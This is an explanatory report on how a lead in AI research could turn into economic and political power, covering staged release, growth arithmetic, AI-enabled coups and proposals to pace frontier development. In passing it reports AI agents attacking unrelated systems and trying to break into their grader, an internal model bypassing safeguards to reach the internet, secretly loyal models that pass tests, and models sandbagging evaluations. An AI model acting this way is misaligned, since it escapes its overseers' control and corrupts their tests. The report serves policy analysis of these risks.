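Staged release gives a model, or its most dangerous abilities, to a small group first and to everyone else later. OpenAI said on 1 September that it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Restricting only those abilities let mathematicians and programmers use most of the model while the company worked on the risk. Restricting a model's ability to do AI research would be harder, because that work draws on the same reasoning and coding skills that ordinary customers pay for.

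Vetted access lets approved outsiders use abilities that the public can't. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, for example, gives approved security researchers models with fewer safeguards, as ZURB notes. This is a sensible way to help defenders, but it does less to address concentration as long as the developer chooses who gets access. Opening up AI research to rival companies would do the most to stop a lead from growing, but rivals are also the applicants a developer has the most reason to reject. An independent body could approve applicants on safety grounds alone.

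Companies can tell outsiders what their internal models can do without giving them access. Anthropic did this in its 186-page August risk report, which revealed that Model 2 existed. OpenAI's figures on its research agents and METR's assessment of Anthropic also provide such information. But the companies largely choose what to reveal, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence. They also have a legal reason to say little. A lawyer quoted by ZURB pointed out that a specific safety promise may count as deceptive marketing if the company fails to keep it. Embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors working inside a company, could check its statements, and the White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside auditors.

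A company could show whether the gap between its internal and public models is growing by regularly reporting when staff first used each major model, how the model scored on the tests given to public models, and what share of the company's compute goes to research. Rivals wouldn't learn how to build the model from these reports, but they would learn how far behind they are and might speed up as a result.

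## How a research lead could become economic and political power

An unreleased model gives its owner little power over other people until the owner finds a use for it. Premise 5, that capability converts into power, could hold in four ways. The leader could earn enormous profits, outgrow every other economy, stop needing the people who now keep it in check, or use AI to seize power outright. These routes depend on different assumptions, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

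### Profits and exclusive rights

A company that makes discoveries faster than its rivals can turn many of them into property. A patent gives it the sole right to use an invention, usually for 20 years from the application, in return for publishing how the invention works. A trade secret needs no application and lasts until someone else learns it or works it out. The company can spend its profits on more chips and use them for research that produces more patents and secrets. 80,000 Hours suggests that a company with even a temporary monopoly on the best AI could earn trillions of dollars a year.

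Without a monopoly, companies would compete on price, and customers would keep most of that money. Suppose AI can do a job that is worth $100 to a customer, and running the model costs $5. A monopolist could charge almost $100. If two companies offer equally good models, each gains by undercutting the other until the price is close to $5, and the customer keeps about $95. If one company's model does work worth $20 more to the customer, that company can charge about $25. Its profit depends on how much better its model is than the next best one, regardless of how valuable AI is in general.

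Competition benefits customers less when chips are scarce. A company with more customers than it can serve has no reason to cut prices, and much of the profit then goes to whoever owns the chips. A drug patent also keeps competitors out, even if their AI is just as good.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers how competition among AI companies could affect the way gains are divided between countries. In its example, American AI systems tell workers in German factories how to build advanced robots. A single AI company could charge a monopoly price and take most of the gains. If several companies competed for the work, the German firms that own the factories might keep most of the gains.

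Anthropic's stock market listing shows how much profit investors expect from one leading company. On 19 November 2026 it sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised about $81 billion, the most of any initial public offering on record. According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, the shares rose 17% that day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. To earn 5% a year on that sum, Anthropic would need almost $90 billion in annual profit. That profit would make it one of the most profitable companies in the world but would equal less than 0.1% of world output.

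A share price averages many possible futures, though, so it can't rule out a small chance of dominance. A 1% chance that Anthropic will be worth $100 trillion would account for $1 trillion of its value. Investors may also expect a government to step in before they could collect the gains, in which case the price would barely reflect the chance of dominance. They are clearly unsure what the company is worth. Fortune reported that the shares fell below $83 within a week and were about 45% above that price by 4 December.

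### The arithmetic of outgrowing the world

A country could also become dominant by growing faster than everyone else for long enough. Suppose it produces a tenth of world output and grows 30% a year, while all other countries together grow 3% a year. The others start out nine times as large, and that ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.30/1.03 each year. The number of years until the country equals all the others combined is

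ln 9 / ln(1.30/1.03) ≈ 9.4

or about nine and a half years. The calculation assumes that both growth rates stay constant, that the other countries don't copy whatever made the leader grow, and that nobody stops it with an embargo or a war. Changing the assumptions gives very different results.

| Assumption changed | Time to equal all the others combined |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years |
| The country starts with a quarter of world output | 4.7 years |
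| The others grow 15% a year | 17.9 years |
| The country doubles its output every year | 3.3 years |
| The others also grow 30% a year after the first five years | Never (its share stops at 26%) |

Copying makes the most difference. A country with a five-year head start ends up with about the same share of world output as the United States has today. That would give the country a great deal of power, but others could still combine against it.

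### Robots that build robots

Even China grew by only about 10% a year in its fastest decades, partly because an economy can't manufacture workers. A country that doubled its factories overnight would have nobody to staff the new ones. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that AI able to do all of people's cognitive work would remove this limit, because it could also control robots, which factories could make. An industrial explosion is the rapid growth that would follow as robots and factories built more of both.

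Binder estimated the speed of this growth from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. For example, making aircraft takes aluminium, and making aluminium takes electricity, ore and machinery. Other tables list each industry's equipment. In the calculation, Binder replaced the workers with robots and chips, then used a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together. Physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If people consumed half of the output and reinvested the rest, it would double every 20 months.

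Expensive robots would hardly slow this growth. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces $30-an-hour labour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Robots and chips are such a small part of total output that a tenfold rise in their cost would not change the growth rate much. Mining is only about 1% of output, so scarcer minerals would not stop growth either. Replacing fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

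The transition would be slower at first, because the world has few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools that make them. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

This is an estimate of what would be physically possible with AI that does not exist yet. Binder thinks current systems are not close to doing everything people can do. The estimate also measures physical output, not its value. A country that made a hundred times as many machines would have to sell each for much less, so its share of world income would grow more slowly than its share of machines. The number of machines matters more for military strength. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start makes four times as many drones as its rival.

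*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that the evidence does not justify high confidence in it. The main reasons for doubt were regulation, physical bottlenecks and uncertainty about how quickly automation could happen.

### Trade and copying

The calculation above used constant growth rates. Forethought argues that growth would accelerate once an economy could turn its output into more labour, and would then follow a curve such as

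Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. On this curve, a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one. Suppose two countries that don't trade start with 60% and 40% of world output. The larger economy is 1.5 times the size of the smaller at first, twice the size when it is halfway to the date at which the formula gives infinity, and six times the size when it is nine tenths of the way there.

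Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow together as one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it cut itself off, the rest of the world could keep trading and outgrow it. A country or group of allies would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest after cutting off trade. The United States and its allies already have that much. Forethought thinks the United States might reach about 70% alone if AI raised its share of world output as much as the industrial revolution raised Britain's, which grew eightfold. Multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output by eight gives the United States a 73% share; the ratio is used because a share of one quarter cannot itself rise eightfold.

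No country can make everything it needs, though. A country that left world trade would have to rebuild whole industries, such as the one that produces the Dutch company ASML's machines for printing circuits. In one of Forethought's examples, every country's output temporarily falls to a third of its previous level. A country whose economy was about to start doubling every year might accept that loss, or threaten to leave to get a trade deal that preserved its lead.

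Forethought finds it hardest to answer the objection that rivals could copy the leader's technology. In the twentieth century, Japan and China grew faster than the United States by adopting existing technologies. A rival can buy a robot and take it apart to copy it. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make the most money by helping foreign factories build the new machines, which would leave those machines abroad. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that its companies badly wanted to make, including sales to friendly democracies.

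Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. It thinks the most likely version is a group of American allies that extends today's controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian states. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks would become rare once AI systems did the research. Fewer leaks could protect methods for training AI, but not the design of a robot that customers can take apart.

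The allies would also have to trust one another. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to take the first step. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold such a group together, and a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

An economic lead may also be temporary, because the leader will eventually run out of technology to discover, and others will catch up. The leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would be very hard to catch.

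A single company is less likely to outgrow the world. Forethought originally estimated that soon after AI could do all human work, the stock of robots and factories would take about a year to double. At that rate, a company that started with $1 trillion of them would take about nine years to pass the rest of the world, whose machines, buildings and other productive capital are worth about $400 trillion. That would give rivals and governments plenty of time to respond. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would take only about nine months. Forethought later added that faster doubling is more plausible if a software intelligence explosion comes first.

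### How quickly the economy adopts AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products and getting people to adopt them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in methods does not cause a sudden change in the economy.

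Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, electric motors did little for productivity. The gains came after factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they trained and organised workers.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Even where mistakes do little harm, people take time to change their habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for no more than 3.5% of working hours.

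Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that once a machine can do a task cheaply, the task loses most of its economic value, and people move to work that is not yet automated. A company whose AI did most of the world's routine work might therefore earn only a modest share of the world's income.

Binder replies that no one knows whether AI able to do all cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few years' delay in adopting it makes little difference. He also expects firms to adopt it much as they hire skilled employees, which takes less reorganisation than bringing in a new kind of machine. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI may be fundamentally different from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually.

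Slow adoption of AI would make it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, even if every country faced the same delay. If rivals can copy a model in three months but factories take ten years to reorganise around it, the leader will lose its advantage in models long before that advantage makes its economy much larger. To outgrow the others, a country would have to lead in adopting AI as well as in building it. But slow adoption does less to prevent a seizure of power, which might require control of only a few institutions.

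The strength of the evidence on adoption also depends on whether AI starts to improve itself. Most of the evidence in the 2025 essay predates agents that can do a day's work. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* criticises people who came round to the essay's view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing, and by the same reasoning one impressive model would not refute that view. But Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. The disagreement over premise 5 is therefore partly a disagreement over premise 2.

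### When rulers and owners need fewer people

Binder points out that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need helps keep governments accountable. A ruler who mistreats everyone risks losing tax revenue and having an army that will not fight. Rulers with enough oil money can already ignore their people, and often do. Binder argues that if machines produced nearly all the wealth and did most of the fighting, every state could become like a petrostate.

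Power could become concentrated without anyone planning it. A government might replace its clerks with AI to save money and its soldiers to save lives, and only later find that it no longer depends on either. Elections would continue, but 80,000 Hours warns that a four-year cycle might be too slow to matter if technology changed completely between votes. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would also have a strong reason to listen to those companies first.

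The same thing could happen inside a company. Employees who sign open letters or talk to reporters have some influence because their companies need their work. If agents did nearly all the research, a company could lose most of its researchers and carry on, and fewer people would know what to report.

But people's political influence does not come only from their work. Pensioners have a lot of influence in most democracies because they vote. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and after decades of large oil revenues it is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. This suggests that good institutions can survive easy money if they are there first. However, Norway still needed Norwegians to run its hospitals, courts and army, so its example can't show what would happen to a state that needed almost nobody.

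People may also stay necessary for longer than Binder expects. In a note about Anthropic's figures on automation, Narayanan predicts that AI will take over any task that someone can specify well, while people do the hard-to-formalise work between tasks. He regards this human bottleneck as essential for keeping control, and thinks that fully automated self-improvement could remove it. The people who do that work could still refuse to do it, but if only a few thousand had the necessary skills, most citizens would have lost their leverage anyway.

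### Seizing power with AI's help

Taking over a government by force has required many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow illegal orders, officials have to keep the state running, and enough of the public has to go along. Coups often fail because some of these people refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

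"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three main dangers. A head of state could demand military and government AI systems that obey him personally instead of the law. Someone involved in building a system could give it a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally in tests but served that person at a critical moment. Or a small group could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. The group might be a company's executives, government officials or both.

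Secret loyalties make internal deployment more worrying. If a company's models help build their successors, a secret loyalty could pass from one generation to the next, and then into the systems the company sells to governments. Outsiders with weaker models might be unable to detect it.

Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, which is some reassurance. A coup of this kind would also be impossible until armies or governments had handed over much important work to AI, and they will presumably be careful about weapons. Other people would have AI too, and could use it to look for signs of a plot. Even a successful coup would give the plotters control of only one country.

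These protections could fail because a government that fears a rival may automate its army before it can test the systems properly. A coup might also need only a small number of automated units. Some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters persuaded the rest of the army to stay out.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, that independent auditors look for secret loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the strongest systems. Sharing access would limit the concentration of capability, which is worth doing even when the people in charge are trustworthy, because other people may replace them.

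### What states and companies can do to each other

Governments have strong defences against a company that becomes too powerful. They can tax its profits, break it up, restrict its sales or take it over. Binder reports that the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a few days after its release because of the model's hacking abilities.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest test so far of whether a state and an AI company can constrain each other. The company asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of military contracts.

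Each side won one ruling. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

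Anthropic was able to refuse the terms of the world's richest military, which then punished it for refusing. The punishment did not stop investors from putting about $81 billion into the company less than two months after the appeals ruling. Independent courts also mattered because they let Anthropic challenge the government.

The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This concern is reasonable and resembles the fear of secret loyalties, because an army that relies on a model depends on whoever can change how the model behaves. But the government's position is also dangerous, because if no supplier may set limits, an official who wants to use AI for mass surveillance doesn't need the supplier's agreement.

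The case is a poor guide to a world with one dominant AI company. The Pentagon could turn to other developers with similar models, and Anthropic had many other customers. A government with no comparable alternative would have to accept the company's terms or take control of the company.

Nationalising an AI company would not necessarily reduce the concentration of power, because it would move control of the models from shareholders to officials who already control an army and a police force. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional future in which the US government merges the country's AI projects under a council of officials and executives, and the executives gradually come to control the council through the AI systems that advise it. Taxing AI companies could spread their income, but the companies would keep control of the models.

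International competition also weakens governments' bargaining position. Binder argues that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would be enormously profitable, so a country that banned the robots would watch others get rich. A government that believes this will find a company's threat to move abroad much more persuasive.

### How experts rank the risk

Experts on AI risk take concentrated power about as seriously as cyberattacks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries, asking them to rate 24 risks over the following five years. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 specialists completed all of them.

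The experts rated severity only for risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this for two futures, one in which companies and governments carried on as before and one with practical, cost-effective precautions. These are the results for the four risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity as things were going | Chance of catastrophe as things were going | Chance of catastrophe with precautions |
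|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The differences in severity are too small to matter. The 18% estimate for power centralisation is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 25%. The experts expected precautions to help less with concentrated power than with competition between developers. One of them called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to benefit from it. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

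The 18% covers unequal benefits as well as world domination by one company or country, so it is not the chance of domination alone. A financial loss of more than $100 billion was also enough to count as a catastrophe. The experts may be more worried than most of their colleagues, since some volunteered for the study. In earlier research on long-range forecasting, specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records did.

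## What it means to pace AI development

Of the four highest-ranked risks in that survey, the experts thought precautions would most reduce competition between AI developers. Several of these developers now propose pacing, a precaution that would slow the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. The idea is popular partly because it is vague. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) complains that "no one knows what that means" or how a government would enforce it.

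### Pacing and other ways to slow down

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as control over when developers in a country build AI above a given capability level. If a model that can run a month-long research project alone would otherwise arrive in March, a policy that delays it until December counts as pacing, whatever the policy restricts.

| Measure | What it forbids | What can continue |
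|---|---|---|
| Ban | Building a certain kind of AI, with no end date | All other AI work |
| Pause | Some or all training of more capable models, for a time | Selling and using existing models |
| Delayed release | Selling a finished model | Training, and using the new model internally |
| Cap on compute | Using more than a set amount or share of chips for research | Research within the cap |
| Pacing | Improving capabilities faster than a chosen rate | Improving them more slowly |

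A cap on compute can pace AI development, but it limits only an input to research and doesn't guarantee slower progress. If better algorithms make each chip twice as useful, halving the number of chips will not slow research. Delaying a model's release hardly slows research either. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November 2026 Anthropic stopped general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards improve. Its staff can keep using those models, so the gap between internal and public models may widen.

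The best-known call for a pause is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, announced his own AI company four months after the letter was published.

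Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on new AI data centres, which would restrict the supply of chips. Companies could still use the chips they had for any purpose, including having AI improve its own software. If a software intelligence explosion is possible, a moratorium would not prevent one, and it would protect companies that had already built their data centres from competition by those that had not.

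### Why companies race although all would prefer to slow down

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to pace or race. The invented numbers below show how much each company values each result.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. A does better by racing either way, and so does B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, applies the term to Anthropic and OpenAI in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

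Suppose instead that A's and B's executives come to believe that racing ahead alone could end in a disaster for their own company too, so that it is worth only 2 to them instead of 4. Each company now does better by pacing if the other paces, but still does better by racing if the other races. This is known as an assurance game, and each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will pace with probability p, then pacing is worth 3p to A on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A does better by pacing if p is above one half.

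More rivals make this harder. If A has four rivals, each with an 80% chance of pacing, and a single racer is enough to spoil the result, the chance that all four pace is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. So A would race, even though it trusts each rival fairly well.

A law could make pacing the best choice even in the prisoner's dilemma. With a penalty worth 2 points, A would get 2 points from racing if B paced and −1 if B raced, less than it would get from pacing in either case. But if inspectors caught only half of the companies that raced, the average penalty would be 1 point, which would only cancel the gain from racing. If inspectors rarely caught companies that raced, the penalty would have to be very large to deter them.

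Executives' statements can't show which of these games they are in, because in both games everyone prefers mutual pacing to mutual racing. The test is whether a company slows down once it can see that its rivals have.

### The employees' statement of July 2026

The statement that employees of frontier companies signed in July has since gained signatures, and *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) now lists 1,386 signatories. They include Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, and Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.

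The signatories made one request, for US support in developing tools for pacing. They did not specify what those tools are, how fast is too fast, who would decide, or what to do about a country that refuses to take part. Leaving these questions open probably made it easier for people from rival companies to sign. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, added a comment that pacing would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

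John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a different reason for signing. He wanted to help establish "common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. This is useful in itself in an assurance game, because a company that knows its rivals' chief scientists want to slow down has more reason to expect those rivals to do so.

### Amodei's first essay and its three steps

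Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had signed the statement. On 12 September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the hack of Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

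He proposed three steps, which don't have to happen in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access to its models, staff and training processes.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

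Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally and has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who get roughly the same access as an employee. Companies already publish long safety reports, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that a long report may still be incomplete. An evaluator inside the company can ask about what the report omits and watch how a model is trained, instead of testing only the finished product.

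Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. But the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that supervisors had noticed some of the bank's problems and had not made it fix them quickly enough. AI evaluators without the power to stop anything could fail in the same way.

### What rivals said, and what OpenAI did

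The heads of the three main American rivals supported Amodei within a day: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. By Monday, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) was describing a global call that was "gaining traction".

They risked little by agreeing but could lose a lot by acting on it. As Martin pointed out, AI shares fell that week, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering. Anthropic went ahead with its own ten weeks after the essay.

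OpenAI was the first to stop training, and it did so because of an accident. One of its internal models had bypassed security safeguards and gained internet access, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. The eleven-day pause was long enough for real improvements, though nobody knows how much it slowed OpenAI's research overall.

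### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the general idea into a five-principle outline for American legislation.

1. *Risk assessment.* Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
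3. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. *A speed limit.* Companies would have to wait before using a new model to improve its successors.
5. *Pacing the frontier.* The government could block the training or use of a model that reached certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

These rules would cover internal deployment, for which Apollo Research found almost no rules in 2025. Amodei also wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm they cause through carelessness.

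The speed limit is the most novel of the five. AI companies have used AI for years to filter data or speed up calculations on their chips, and Amodei sees no danger in that. The other extreme is what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without any human involvement or understanding. To draw a line between them, he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

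Safety work would be exempt, since the restriction covers only capabilities research. During the wait, staff could test the new model, look for signs of deception, or use it to find holes in the company's own security. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, the part that slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

### Anthropic's own delays

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own, as an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on the capabilities of later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that the wait could get longer.

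Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the models' alignment. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident had caused the delay. The delay will last longer if Amodei isn't satisfied by January, according to The Next Web's Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following.

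Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in full in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks is substantial compared with a three-month lead, but Anthropic's researchers can spend that time improving the methods they will use in January, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

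Not all of its rivals have slowed down. The day before the essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in the abilities of its Gemini models. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay on the same day as Amodei's. Lotz reports that they proposed shared safety standards and adjustable limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

### How much time the waiting would buy

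The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, worked out the most that Anthropic's 14 days could add. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, and that no progress at all would happen during the waits:

6 × 14 = 84 days

For the longer waiting period, the same calculation gives 360 to 540 days (6 × 60 to 6 × 90), or about one to one and a half years.

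The true delay would probably be much shorter, because research carries on with the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research s₁ times as fast as people alone, the new one would make it s₂ times as fast, and the wait lasts W days. With the new model, the company would have needed only W · s₁/s₂ days to do the same work. The wait therefore costs it

W × (1 − s₁/s₂)

days. If the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one multiplies it by 2.5, a 60-day wait costs 12 days. If each model is twice as good a research assistant as the last, the cost is 30 days per generation, or 180 days over six generations. The wait costs the full 60 days only if research without the new model comes to a halt.

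The formula also shows why a waiting period has the greatest effect when AI is improving fastest. A rule that holds companies back only a little now would hold them back much more in an intelligence explosion, when each model is far better than the one before. As the AI Futures Project points out, people who doubt that such an explosion will happen should find the rule easy to accept.

Two more detailed estimates appeared within days of the essay. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, which he called generous. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

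| Estimate | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over six generations | 84 days | 360–540 days (60–90 days each) |
| Lifland, until AI does all AI research | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60–90 days each) |
| Lifland, until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days each) |
| Gould and Bostock, until superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days each) |

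Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Lifland also stresses how uncertain his figures are. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects the true delay is a little longer.

In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His waiting period would probably add less than half a year. If each model doubles the speed of research, gaining a full year over six generations would require waiting about four months per generation.

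A cap on research compute might do more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting capabilities research to 15% of each company's compute, and roughly estimates that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, when extra time is probably worth more because there are more capable models to study. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a forum post by elifland and romeo (2026), rates caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better, and favours using both if politics allows.

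California may be the first to try this. On 8 December 2026 a state senator introduced SB 27, which combines a cap on research compute with a waiting period and would take effect in April 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues strongly support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026), though they advised one of its sponsors.

### Would companies use the time well?

Amodei thinks the 2023 letter came too early because researchers could not have made much use of a pause. Models of that period couldn't carry out long tasks or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later ones. He calls current models an almost endless "gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong.

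This is a good argument that extra time is worth more now than it was in 2023, but weaker evidence that companies would use the time for safety. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay both led to better security, but protecting a computer network is a problem that engineers largely know how to solve. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a system much more capable than its developers has the goals they intended. Lifland expects solving that problem to take many years, not one or two.

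A waiting period also doesn't require anyone to do safety research. A company could spend the 60 days preparing training data for its next model. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests that companies devote a minimum share of their compute, eventually perhaps 25%, to safety research and publish the results. Regulators would find it difficult to judge which research counts as safety, because much of it also improves capabilities. Training with human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and then helped to make ChatGPT a commercial success. The publication requirement avoids the need for this judgement, because a company that used its safety allowance to improve capabilities would be paying for research that its rivals could also use.

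### Can anyone measure progress?

A waiting period for "significantly" more capable models needs a way to decide which models qualify. One option is an index that combines many benchmarks, with some questions kept private so developers can't train on them. Even then, companies might train a model to do badly when tested. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this, for instance by giving the model extra training on research tasks and seeing whether its score jumps.

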